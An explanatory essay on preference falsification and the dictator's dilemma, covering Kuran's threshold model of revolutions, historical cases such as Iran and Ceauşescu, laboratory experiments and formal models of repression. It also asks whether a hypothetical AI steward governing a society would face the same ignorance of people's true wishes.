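# Preference falsification and the ignorance of all-powerful rulers

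## What is the dictator's dilemma, and why might it apply to an AI ruler?

The dictator's dilemma is a problem in political science about what a powerful ruler can know. People who fear a ruler hide their complaints, so the more they fear the ruler, the less the ruler may understand them and the more reason the ruler may have to worry. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) gave the problem its best-known form in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book on the political economy of dictatorship. The wider body of work on why people misstate their wishes in public deals with human rulers, but it also raises the question of whether a future AI, much more capable than any person and trusted by a society to govern it, would face the same problem.

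Wintrobe observes that dictators have enormous power over people, but that this power cannot give them "the minds of their subjects". Threats and bribes, however large, do not help, because a ruler who can compel or buy worship has no way to find out whether the worshippers mean it.

Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Nero often entered musical contests, but he found the art scene in Rome unsatisfying and left for Greece. Wintrobe quotes the Roman biographer Suetonius, who says that the Greek cities that held contests had begun sending Nero every lyre prize they had. Nero saw their delegates before anyone else and invited them to private dinners, where some of them begged him to sing and applauded loudly when he did. He concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

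The prizes were no evidence of how well he played, because cities sent them whether they loved his music or disliked it. Economists call this pooling. People with different private preferences all send the same signal, so the signal reveals nothing about who holds which preference. Fear was only part of the reason. The delegates also got early audiences and good dinners, and a ruler who rewards praise will hear praise whether or not he threatens anyone.

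Wintrobe argues in his book that the more a ruler threatens his subjects, the more they fear to say or do anything that might displease him. The ruler therefore knows less about what they really think, and the greater his power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid" (quoted in Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*). The essay *The economics of dictatorship*, drawing on the same book, describes the subjects' own dilemma. They want the ruler to believe that they love him, because only then are they safe from him.

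Gehlbach and colleagues remark that many scholars of autocracy would treat the first step as an axiom. The second is less certain, because the secret police who silence complaints also stop revolts. The researchers weigh these two effects against each other in a formal model. A ruler might therefore be both ignorant and secure, which matters a good deal for an AI ruler.

### Xenophon's tyrant

The complaint is much older than political economy. Xenophon's *Hiero* imagines a conversation, set around 474 BC, between Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, and the visiting poet Simonides. Simonides supposes that tyrants enjoy more of every pleasure than other people do, including the pleasure of hearing, since courtiers praise everything a tyrant says and nobody insults him to his face. Hiero answers that he gets no pleasure from the silence of people who plainly think ill of him, or from praise he suspects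 is flattery. Simonides immediately concedes that the sweetest praise comes from people who are entirely free.

Hiero adds that a tyrant cannot read kindness as a sign of affection, the way an ordinary man can when someone he loves is kind to him without being forced. Frightened people imitate affection as closely as they can, and the plots against tyrants come most often from those who most pretend to love them. People stand up when he enters and bring him presents, but most people will bring presents to a man they hate, especially if they expect him to harm them. Hiero also cannot go and look for himself, because he has to stay away from the great festivals other men travel to, where the crowd would be stronger than he is.

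Nero and Hiero are ignorant in different ways. Nero believes the applause is sincere. Hiero believes none of it and assumes that everyone hates him, but he is also guessing, because he still does not know which of the people praising him would be glad to see him dead.

Simonides proposes a remedy close to the modern idea of a benevolent ruler. He advises Hiero to leave punishment to others but give out rewards himself, to offer prizes for good farming, trade and finding new revenue, and to order his bodyguards to protect every citizen. His subjects would then love him, Simonides says. Hiero has already conceded that people can honour a benefactor sincerely. Xenophon has him say that they make way for one "through love and not through fear". But Simonides says that a well-loved ruler would still need the bodyguards, because some people grow wilder the more they have.

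The remedy may well produce affection, but the ruler can't easily tell whether it has. People have a reason to feign affection for a ruler who hands out all the rewards, just as the Greek delegates had a reason to flatter Nero.

### Private and public preferences

Current work on preference falsification uses terms from the economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), which distinguishes private from public preferences. A private preference is what a person would express if no one could reward or punish the answer. Kuran's test for it is the position the person would take in a secret ballot. A public preference is what the person conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing, under social or political pressure, a public preference that differs from one's private preference. Kuran treats this choice as a trade-off, in which a person gains rewards or avoids penalties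 but loses integrity.

People falsify their preferences even when there is no dictator. A student does so when she argues in an essay for a view she rejects because she thinks the professor holds it. A 2025 post on the economics website Econlib describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. Some 88 per cent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically, and more than 80 per cent said they had handed in work that misrepresented their views to suit a professor. There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. One reader of the post could not find the underlying study, thought the researchers had an evident opinion of their own, and wondered whether students who misrepresent their views to please professors had also done so in the interviews.

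The political example is Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's Communist leader. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara, before a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. He had some reason to expect support, because tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in August 1968 when he denounced the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia. This time the crowd jeered, and video shows his shock. Within four days he and his wife were dead. Gehlbach and colleagues judge that he had apparently been unaware of his unpopularity. The cheers of 1968 may have been sincere and many later ones presumably were not, but they would have sounded the same to him.

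Things other than falsification can leave a ruler uninformed, and the secret-ballot test helps tell them apart. Someone who keeps quiet at a meeting withholds a preference, so a ruler who notices the silence at least knows that he lacks an answer, whereas falsification gives him a wrong one. Flattery is praise meant to please, and it can be sincere. It becomes falsification when the flatterer would say something else in a secret ballot. Much falsification flatters nobody, such as a farmer's false claim to be content with his grain quota. Honest error isn't falsification, because an official who miscounts the harvest would report the same wrong figure in secret. Removing the pressure to lie therefore wouldn't correct the figure.

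People misstate what they know as well as what they want. In a famous Chinese story, Zhao Gao, chancellor in the last years of the Qin dynasty, wanted to revolt but feared that the court officials would not obey him, so he tested them by presenting a deer at court and calling it a horse. The test taught the whole court that telling the truth would be dangerous. As *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on political authority in the age of algorithms, points out, it was not meant to mislead anyone about the animal. Officials who said "deer" marked themselves as threats, while those who said "horse" showed that they would obey regardless of what they saw.

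This is usually called knowledge falsification. It means concealing or misstating what one knows or believes to be true, which limits what others can learn. It can hurt even a ruler who doesn't care about being popular, because he still needs to know how much grain there is. Zhao Gao, a subordinate with plans of his own, set out to produce it, so it was not an accidental result of the court's fear.

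### Another dilemma with the same name

Writers on technology also use "dictator's dilemma" for the question of whether a government should admit communication networks that help both the economy and the opposition. Waging Nonviolence's *The political costs of clamping down on the internet* (2011), which discusses Hosni Mubarak's failed attempt to stifle dissent in Egypt by cutting off the internet, reports that the term is credited to Christopher Kedzie. In a 1995 presentation preserved on an Elon University page, Kedzie, then at the RAND Graduate School, quoted a warning that governments that suppress the new technologies endanger their economic growth. Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, uses a clearer name, the dictator's "digital dilemma". Wintrobe's dilemma would arise even without these networks, and it is the one relevant to rule by an AI.

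### The AI steward

Suppose a society entrusts its government to an AI steward, a hypothetical system that is far more capable than people and that its makers meant to be benevolent. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) places AI rule in a line with Plato's philosopher-king, Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasure and pain, and the central planning that Friedrich Hayek criticised. In its account, all of them shared the premise that "the one who sees more governs better". The paper grants that AI sometimes sees more than people do, but argues that an AI sees best in the areas its training favoured and that seeing more gives it no right to decide. The second point concerns legitimacy. A prior, factual question is whether a steward would see more of what people have reason to hide.

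That question has two parts. Would people misreport to a steward? And if they did, could it tell?

A dictator's ignorance sometimes ends in revolution, as Ceauşescu's did, and the revolution at least reveals the discontent people had hidden. An AI steward that nobody could overthrow would not have the insecurity of Wintrobe's dictator, but it could still be ignorant of what people wanted. The harm would then fall on the people it governed, who would live under policies based on wishes they had only pretended to have.

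There is a good case that a steward would escape the problem altogether. Wintrobe's argument starts from threats, and a ruler with nothing to fear from its critics need not threaten them. It need not be vain like Nero, either. Nor would it be stuck at home like Hiero, since it could watch every festival at once. If people hid their real views, it could compare what they said with what they bought, read and did across a whole population, and infer more than any secret police could.

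The opposing case begins with the fact that even a gentle steward would decide things that people care about. Someone who wants more flood relief has a reason to overstate the damage, even if the steward never punishes anyone. This is strategic misreporting: giving a false report to change a decision in one's own favour, with or without fear of punishment. People might also doubt that the steward would stay gentle. A promise not to punish critics encourages candour only in those who believe it, and people who cannot remove the steward might prefer not to test the promise.

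Better inference creates its own problem, because people respond to it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the dominant approach to building AI treats the world as a fixed source of data and other people as patterns to predict. In the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a does not depend on the decision-maker's policy, π. Once other people adapt to that policy, the probability depends on it and becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). For example, when employers start to screen applications by algorithm, candidates may rewrite their résumés. The more aggressively a system exploits regularities in past behaviour, the more reason people have to change that behaviour, and the sooner the regularities disappear. In the extreme case,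 Trivedi and colleagues describe an AI that can anticipate every sequence of events except those that include the response to its own deployment.

People might not stay ahead of a steward, however. The limiting case assumes that the steward has a blind spot, but a steward that modelled people's reactions to itself might not have one. Trivedi and colleagues also note that AI systems can change in days, while an organisation might need months and laws and customs can take years. That speed would favour the steward in a contest between concealment and detection. Their argument is still a strong reason not to treat people's behaviour before the steward arrived as a guide to their behaviour under it. A secret ballot informs a ruler because voters believe it is secret, and they might not believe that anything they did was secret from a superhuman observer.

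## Why do people hide what they want, and why is everyone then surprised?

Outside a voting booth, other people can see which side a person takes and reward or punish her for it. Kuran builds his theory of revolution on that fact. *Sparks and prairie fires* sets out a small mathematical model of one citizen deciding what to say, which he had developed in two 1987 papers, and works out what happens when a whole society of such citizens watch one another. He wanted to explain why revolutions look inevitable afterwards even though hardly anybody expects them beforehand, including the people who lead them.

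### One citizen's choice

The model places political positions on a line from 0 to 1, with the government at 0 and an organised opposition at 1. Both positions are fixed. A citizen has a private preference, x, somewhere on the line, and must choose a public preference, y. She trades off rewards against integrity by choosing the y that maximises R(y) + N(y | x). R(y) is her reputational utility, which comes from how other people treat her, and N(y | x) measures her integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x.

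Who governs does not affect that calculation. One person among millions has almost no effect on the outcome, so she takes it as given and thinks only about how her own words will affect her. Kuran shares this assumption with the economist Gordon Tullock, but Tullock's theory of revolution also leaves out integrity, so his citizens change sides as soon as the other side offers them more. In Iran, though, the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once, and some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. A convinced monarchist will desert later than a lukewarm one if he finds lying harder.

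Reputation depends on numbers. People in a political movement give one another company, support and a sense of importance, so each side has more to offer the more supporters it has. Write S for the share of society that the citizen expects to back the opposition openly. Her two main options are then worth:

- backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the rewards from each side. Kuran assumes that saying exactly what she thinks always leaves her worse off than supporting one of the two sides, because parties treat people who think independently harshly.

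As S grows, the first option loses value and the second gains it. Her threshold is the share of visible opposition at which she switches and openly joins it. If f, F and N are straight lines with the same slope and both sides offer the same basic reward, she joins when S + x is at least (1 − S) + (1 − x), which simplifies to S ≥ 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 joins once she expects a fifth of society to have done so, and someone at 0.3 waits for seven-tenths.

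If integrity matters b times as much as reputation, the threshold becomes ½ + b(½ − x). As b falls towards zero, everyone's threshold approaches one half, and people follow the majority whatever they think. When b is 2, the citizen at 0.8 has a threshold below zero, so she will speak out alone. A flat bonus for loyalty or a flat penalty for dissent raises everyone's threshold by the same amount.

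The model makes many assumptions, and Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, doubts the integrity term in particular. Many people, he says, do not care at all about expressing themselves, and those who want to cultivate their individuality might do it by disagreeing with everyone instead of by telling the truth. He also thinks people often speak because they hope to affect the decision. In a small group a speech may well be decisive, and someone trying to sway the group might exaggerate her views or tone them down. People may also copy others because they trust their judgment, as diners in a Korean restaurant do when they let one person order. These objections do not refute the model for a country of millions, where one voice is negligible, but the model would be a poor guide to a cabinet meeting.

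### A society of ten

Thresholds matter because each person's decision changes what the next person sees. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* defines a threshold sequence as a list of people ordered by how many dissidents each needs to see before joining them. A standard example has ten people, with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent.

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition is 10 per cent. The next two people will join only if they see 20 per cent, so they keep quiet, as does everyone after them. Nine people out of ten therefore support the government in public. If thresholds equal 1 − x, where x is a person's private preference, the average private preference is 0.53, slightly on the opposition's side of the middle.

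Now suppose an official insults the second person, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins the lone dissident, raising open opposition to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which raises it to 30 per cent and brings in the fourth, and so on until the ninth person has joined. Only the tenth, who would need to see unanimous opposition, stays loyal. Open opposition has risen from 10 per cent to 90, while the average private preference has risen from 0.53 to 0.54.

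The same insult could easily have had little effect. If the third person's threshold had been 30 per cent instead of 20, the second person would still have joined, but opposition would have stopped at 20 per cent. A ruler watching the crowd could not tell these two societies apart beforehand, and neither could the people in them. Knowing the average discontent would not help either, because ten people who all have a private preference of 0.8 will all have a threshold of 20 per cent, and with nobody to go first, they will all cheer.

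Models of this kind go back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, describe one of his versions, in which groups of 100 people are drawn at random from the same large population with normally distributed thresholds. The groups have nearly identical averages, but small random differences between them make their cascades stop at very different sizes. To predict a cascade, a ruler would therefore need more than an honest poll. He would need to know precisely how each person's willingness to act depends on everyone else's.

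Beliefs can start a cascade, just as grievances can. If a false rumour convinced the original ten people that 20 per cent of them were already in opposition, the two people with thresholds of 20 would join, and opposition would again climb to 90 per cent.

Kuran gives discontent a smaller role than the ten-person example does. In his 1989 diagrams, the government's rewards are so large that even its fiercest private enemies stay silent while everyone else does. A rise in discontent can then help create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one. That requires a change in what people expect of one another or in the relative rewards of the two sides. He quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." He also cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between the level of collective violence and the degree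 of mass discontent. The ten-person society differs because one person will oppose the government alone, so someone whose private views change already has an opponent to join.

He also proposes a measure of a calm society's revolutionary potential. It subtracts the jump in expected opposition needed to set off a revolution from the rise in open opposition the revolution would bring, then divides the result by the largest rise possible. Two diagrams show societies with no open opposition. In the first, a bandwagon would start only if people believed that more than half of society had joined the opposition, and it would carry opposition to 80 per cent, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. In the second, the opposition has found money for better rewards. A belief that just over 20 per cent had joined would now be enough to bring in the whole society, so the potential is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

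### Three revolutions that nobody expected

Kuran's historical evidence concerns France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. In each case, he asks what rulers, rebels and foreign observers believed shortly before the regime fell.

For France, Kuran relies on Alexis de Tocqueville, who worked from documents written before the revolution. Louis XVI had no idea that a revolt was coming and regarded the middle class, which became its backbone, as his strongest support. The aristocracy was preoccupied with royal encroachments on its own rights. Kuran adds that even Frederick the Great of Prussia did not foresee the trouble in France, though this may be less surprising because Frederick died in 1786, three years before the revolution.

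Russia is a less clear example, because it had already had a revolution in 1905 and nobody thought the tsar entirely secure. Still, in a speech in Switzerland at the start of 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before the revolution came. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador reported to London, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious". The next day the tsarina called the general strike a hooligan movement and thought very cold weather would probably keep the strikers at home.

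Iran's revolution is the best-documented example of this surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. The Soviet Union backed him until the last few weeks, and China, Britain, Turkey and Pakistan supported him almost to the end. In May 1978 the empress asked who "this Khomeini" was. In June the Shah and the leaders of Iran's pro-Soviet communist party still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Ayatollah Khomeini himself was publicly promising his followers in the spring of 1978 that the monarchy would soon collapse, but he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, his aides expected his exile to continue and were searching for somewhere he could live after April, when France's permission for him to stay would expire.

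Khomeini's doubts are the most telling item on this list. A king may believe flattery, and an intelligence service may be lazy or tell its masters what they want to hear. But Khomeini had every reason to look for signs that the Shah was weak, and good contacts among people who hated the Shah, and he could not see the weakness either.

These reports show that people were surprised, but not that hidden preferences caused the surprise, and the evidence for that differs across the three cases. In Iran, there is some direct evidence that people hid their views. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, and many later said they had resented having to. Senior bureaucrats criticised the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of monarchy, but only among family and close friends. Several clerics who became prominent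 under the Islamic republic had been restrained in public until just before the revolution, and some had served in organisations linked to the government.

It was no secret in Russia that peasants wanted land, workers felt exploited, and soldiers hated their conditions. People misjudged whether the army would shoot. The regiments that normally protected the tsar were at the front, and raw recruits had taken their place in Petrograd. On 23 February rumours of a food shortage filled the streets with queues. Some 20,000 locked-out workers and hundreds of off-duty soldiers were also outside, and many women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. The recruits' discipline collapsed when they met the crowd, and within four days the monarchy was gone. Hidden preferences explain part of this, since no soldier could know how many others would refuse an order, but much of the rest was coincidence.

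The French and Iranian governments had also both recently become milder. Louis's officials had lost the will to repress. The Shah, hoping to pre-empt criticism from the American president Jimmy Carter, gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials of civilians to the public. In the model, a government that punishes dissent less lowers everyone's threshold at once. If all ten people in the original example had thresholds ten points lower, everyone would join the cascade, even the tenth person, although nobody's private preferences had changed.

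Opposition leaders work on expectations as well. Khomeini used strikes and demonstrations to persuade people, especially the soldiers, that almost everyone was against the Shah. Kuran's model gives influential people more weight, so a lieutenant in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region. Khomeini told his followers that the soldiers were their brothers and that they should appeal to the soldiers' hearts even if the soldiers fired on them. He needed the soldiers to believe that many of their comrades agreed with him, even if he didn't know how many did.

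Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the account to Eastern Europe in 1989, where the fall of Ceauşescu was the last and bloodiest of a series of collapses. He argues that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of communist rule, misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising and made governments they despised seem invincible. Some of those governments carried out opinion research but restricted who saw it. Every issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to the researchers who received it that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". A secret poll could inform the rulers, provided people answered honestly, but citizens could not learn from it what others thought.

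Like the rulers they replaced, revolutionaries who take power don't know what people privately want. Once support for the new order becomes unanimous, it includes people who privately preferred the old one and changed sides because everyone else had. The crowds that shouted "Death to the Shah" included people who had done well under him and had a lot to lose from clerical rule. Kuran thinks this is why revolutionary governments so often turn on their own supporters. Iran's revolutionary government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in the demonstrations. Its leaders had just watched a seemingly loyal population publicly turn against the Shah within months, and had no way to tell which of their own followers might change sides again.

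### Tests in a laboratory and on a computer

Historians can seldom check what people privately wanted, but experimenters can, because they can assign preferences to their subjects. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's well-known experiments, which Rasmusen cites from Kuran's 1995 book, 32 per cent of the real subjects went along with an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines after the experimenter's confederates had given it. Those experiments show people conforming at a single moment, but not how public opinion catches up after private opinion shifts.

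Duffy and Lafky (2021) built a game for that purpose in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*. They put 288 undergraduates into 24 groups of twelve. In each period, every player had a private type, X or Y, and chose an action, X or Y, which the computer added to a published total. A player whose action matched her type earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group choosing the same action. A player who went against her type earned a smaller sum multiplied by that share. The smaller sum was $3 in half the groups, which made conformity fairly unattractive, and $6.43 in the others.

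Everyone began as an X. In half the groups, players knew that exactly one of them turned into a Y each period. In the other half, there was a 75 per cent chance of a change each period, so players could only estimate how many had changed. Each group of twelve played two games of twenty periods, and all the players were Ys by the end of every game. The instructions did not mention lying or preferences.

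A player might hide her type because she would lose money by switching alone. Suppose all twelve players have become Ys but still choose X. Under high pressure to conform, each earns $6.43. A player who switches alone earns a twelfth of $9, or 75 cents. If all twelve switched together, each would earn the full $9.

| Pressure to conform | Changes of type | Choices against own type | Periods until a quarter chose Y | Periods from a quarter to all |
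|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Certain | 9% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Low | Uncertain | 11% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| High | Certain | 24% | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| High | Uncertain | 31% | 9.6 | 2.4 |

The last two columns are averages from the second game and leave out two groups that never switched. They fit the cascade story well. Under higher pressure, there was more falsification and the change started later, but the collapse was then much faster. Under low pressure, people disagreed openly for longer, so an observer would have had more warning.

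The two groups that never switched both faced high pressure. They chose X almost without exception through all forty periods, although every member would have preferred Y in the last part of each game. In one of these groups, the changes were certain, and members kept choosing X even though they could work out from the thirteenth period that all twelve wanted the same thing.

That result complicates the usual account of hidden preferences, in which people stay silent because they do not know how many others agree with them. These players knew, or could have known, but they had no assurance that the others would act. In general, uncertainty about types mattered little. Groups with random changes switched later in the game, but when Duffy and Lafky counted by the number of Ys instead of by periods, they found no significant difference. Announcing that most citizens secretly oppose a policy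 might therefore do less than hoped, unless the announcement also gave citizens a reason to expect others to act too.

Players also falsified their preferences in both directions. Those who became Ys early tended to keep choosing X at first. Those who became Ys late often started choosing Y before their own type had changed, because they could see the group moving that way. A ruler who judged opinion by these public choices would first underestimate support for the new opinion and then overestimate it.

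The experiment shows that people who are rewarded for conforming behave roughly as threshold models predict, and that a group can stay stuck in a position that all its members dislike. But its designers built that reward into the payoffs, so it can't show whether people outside a laboratory feel such pressure or how strong it is. Participants risked losing a few dollars at most, not going to prison.

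Another gap in Kuran's theory is that its formulas use the share of opposition in the whole society, whereas people see only their street, their workplace and perhaps the television. Computer simulations have examined this gap by varying each citizen's "zone of knowledge", meaning how much of the population's behaviour he or she can observe. The simulated citizens occupy a grid whose edges wrap round, fall into nine classes according to how inclined they are to show their hostility to the regime, and react to what they see others do.

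With some refinements, the theory reproduced the pattern it was meant to explain, in which cascades were rare but spread through most of the population when they occurred. The zone of knowledge strongly affected how likely cascades were. The range of vision of the early followers, who join soon after the first dissidents, mattered considerably more than the first dissidents' influence.

The ten-person society illustrates one way this could happen. The lone dissident is 10 per cent of the society, too little for a neighbour with a threshold of 20 per cent. But if that neighbour can see only four people and the dissident is one of them, she sees 25 per cent opposition and joins. Somebody equally discontented on the other side of town sees no opposition. A simulation can show that this mechanism is enough to produce rare and sweeping revolts, but not that it produced the ones in Tehran or Leipzig.

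### An explanation for everything?

The obvious worry about hidden preferences is that a theorist can claim people were hiding their hatred of a regime whether it falls or survives. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, argues that preference falsification can be diagnosed only after an uprising, because beforehand a nation of falsifiers looks exactly like a nation of contented citizens. This makes it dangerously easy for writers to read their own opinions into other people's silence. Slee suspects this of Kuran's claim that Americans privately opposed affirmative action but were afraid to say so. He also asks why Kuran says nothing about Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, where no successful internal revolt revealed what people had thought.

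Slee's complaint has some force because people now apply the theory to such a wide range of cases. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, lists the French Revolution, the Arab Spring, the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and the fall of affirmative action as movements that were hard to anticipate because people hid their preferences. That may be true of all of them, but elections can also surprise people because the polls had poor samples or because voters changed their minds late, and neither involves hiding a preference.

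Kuran replies that once a revolution has happened, people easily notice the evidence that pointed towards it and lose sight of the evidence against it. Marxist historians of 1917 point to decades of strikes but tend to overlook that there were far fewer in the last decade before the revolution than in the previous one. Writers who blame Iran's revolution on falling oil revenue pay little attention to Turkey, Brazil and India, where the economic shocks of the 1970s hurt many people and no revolution followed. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how something had turned out overestimated what anyone could have foreseen, and training reduced this bias but didn't remove it. On this view, the rival theories explain too much, because their proponents find in hindsight a great cause that everyone should have seen at the time.

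This is a fair point against the rivals, but Kuran's own theory needs evidence too, and some of his evidence has a weakness that the theory predicts. After a revolution, people exaggerate how early they lost faith in the old regime, because it is safer to appear to have been on the winning side. Iranians who said in 1980 that they had joined the Shah's party against their will had good reason to say so whether or not it was true. Kuran acknowledges the problem in a note, and he praises Tocqueville for avoiding it by relying almost entirely on documents from before 1789.

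Slee goes too far, however, when he says that nobody can observe the difference in advance. Kuran's test is the secret ballot, which sometimes happens. Slee himself mentions the Nicaraguan election of 1990, where a poll on the eve of the vote got the result wrong, and objects that Kuran was quick to blame the error on Sandinista oppression. The objection is reasonable, since one poll can fail in many ways. But a gap between what people tell an interviewer and how they vote in secret is the kind of evidence he says is unavailable, and it doesn't require an uprising. Survey researchers have since found ways to look for such gaps under sitting rulers. A successful measurement also wouldn't make the theory redundant, as Slee suggests it would, because the theory can hold even if a pollster knows citizens' preferences, as long as the citizens can't see one another's.

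He also borrows a deeper objection from Hannah Arendt, who wrote that in politics "obedience and support are the same". Everyone in Tripoli supported Muammar Gaddafi until everyone opposed him, and on this view it makes little sense to ask what they "really" felt apart from the threats, bribes and hopes that moved them. That may be right for a ruler who only wants compliance today, but it fails for anyone who needs to know what people will do when the threats or bribes change, and for a ruler who wants to give people what they would choose freely.

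Some criticisms of Kuran's particular assumptions are stronger. He supposes that joining the opposition gets safer as it grows. Slee points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, and that many protesters deliberately seek confrontation. People may join a large protest because it matters more, or because a divided country has forced them to pick a side. Threshold models can accommodate this because they only require that more people join when more have already joined, but the reason people join would then have little to do with concealment. A model with only two camps also cannot distinguish Iran, where the fiercest opponents moved first and moderates followed, from the Tiananmen protests of 1989, which began moderately and grew more radical.

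The theory makes the rather unusual prediction that political revolutions will keep surprising people, a claim Kuran (1995) put in his title, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. This prediction is weak on its own, because even a bad theory of revolution is compatible with people failing to foresee one. Rubin (2014), in *Centralized Institutions and Cascades*, makes a sharper prediction. He uses a general model of cascades to argue that sweeping ones are more likely under regimes with centralised coercive power, which he defines as the ability to impose more than one kind of sanction, such as legal and religious penalties together. Such regimes suppress small disturbances more easily. One could check his prediction against a list of regimes and their collapses without knowing anybody's private thoughts. It would also count against the theory's core claim if regimes regularly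 fell without warning in countries where trustworthy secret surveys had just found that people were content.

In 1989, Kuran hoped that surveys measuring the gap between private and public opinion would make revolutions easier to foresee, and he mentioned promising work on this at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation. He also saw that, even with better data, announcing that a country was close to revolution could change the outcome. Citizens would learn that others shared their discontent and might revolt at once, but the government would also be warned and might act first.

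## Does more repression leave a ruler less secure?

On the evening of 20 December 1989, Ceauşescu ranted on national television about the unrest in Timişoara. Viewers concluded that something serious must have happened there. He then decided to hold a rally in Bucharest the next day and broadcast it live. In *21 decembrie. Bucuresti*, a chapter from his 1996 dissertation on the revolution, Hall (2013) thinks the rally was very likely Ceauşescu's own idea and that no party leader around him dared to object.

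According to the Center for History and New Media's *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989*, the regime bused people in to such rallies and told them where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing. For this rally, officials picked almost 100,000 workers from Bucharest's main factories. Ceauşescu had been speaking for a few minutes when a disturbance in the crowd made him stop mid-sentence. Before anyone could cut the broadcast, viewers across the country had heard screams and shouts of "Timişoara!" and seen his bewildered face. The transmission resumed about three minutes later, and he announced that the leadership had that morning approved higher minimum wages and pensions. By Hall's account, he finished the speech, and state television repeated it in the evening with cheering dubbed over the noise. By then people were demonstrating in the main cities of Transylvania.

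Historians disagree about what set off the disturbance. In some accounts a few people shouted slogans and then pushed out through the crowd in fear, and in others somebody let off firecrackers. Bulgarian and Yugoslav correspondents reported that day that police had used tear gas on demonstrators trying to reach the square, which panicked the people already there. If so, the regime's own repression ruined its show of support. The historian Maria Bucur, interviewed by the Center for History and New Media, stresses that nobody had ever booed at one of these gatherings before, and that hearing thousands of others do it made people feel they could too, which fits Kuran's idea of thresholds.

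The speech seems to illustrate Wintrobe's dilemma, since fear had produced the applause that misled Ceauşescu. But fear and applause had also kept him in power for more than two decades.

### When to trust the cheers

Gehlbach, Luo, Shirikov and Vorobyev built their model to separate these two effects of repression. The version published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2025 is a game between a ruler and an opposition who both want power. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular with the citizens, but both observe the same public signal, such as a crowd that cheers or jeers. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. After seeing what he has done, the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

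Four numbers determine what happens:

- p is the chance that the ruler is popular, as everyone judges it before hearing the crowd.
- q is the chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers anyway. A popular ruler always gets them.
- π is the ruler's payoff from mobilising. Holding power is worth 1, and mobilising costs him 1 − π.
- k is the opposition's cost of making a challenge, when winning power would be worth 1.

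Repression raises both q and π. Frightened people are more likely to cheer a ruler they dislike, which makes cheers less informative. But a repressive ruler already has security forces on the payroll and doesn't have to send out conscripts who might be disloyal, so mobilising is less expensive and less risky for him.

If the crowd jeers, there is no dilemma. Everybody now knows that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises and the opposition stays at home. Cheers are harder to interpret, because they can come about in two ways. The ruler may be popular, which has probability p, or he may be unpopular and receive cheers regardless, which has probability (1 − p)q. The chance that a ruler who hears cheers really is popular is therefore:

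p / (p + (1 − p)q)

This is the posterior, the estimate that the ruler and the opposition share after hearing the crowd. When q is 0, it equals 1, and the ruler can believe what he hears. As q approaches 1, it falls back toward p, and both sides learn almost nothing from the cheers.

The opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if the chance that he is unpopular, which is 1 minus the posterior, is greater than k. This is the case when q is greater than k/(1 − k) × p/(1 − p). If a ruler who expects a challenge mobilises, he gets π for certain. If he doesn't, he survives only if he is popular, so his expected payoff is the posterior. He therefore mobilises when π is greater than the posterior.

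Suppose that p and k are both 0.4 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that repression keeps q and π equal as it raises them. The opposition starts to disbelieve the cheers when q passes 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.444. The ruler starts to mobilise when q passes the solution of q = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6q), which is about 0.549. Between those two values, the opposition bets that the cheers are false while the ruler still relies on them and does not mobilise.

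| q and π | Chance he is popular, after cheers | What happens after cheers | Overall chance that he falls | Ruler's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | No mobilisation, no challenge | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | No mobilisation, challenge | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | Mobilisation, no challenge | 0 | 0.70 |

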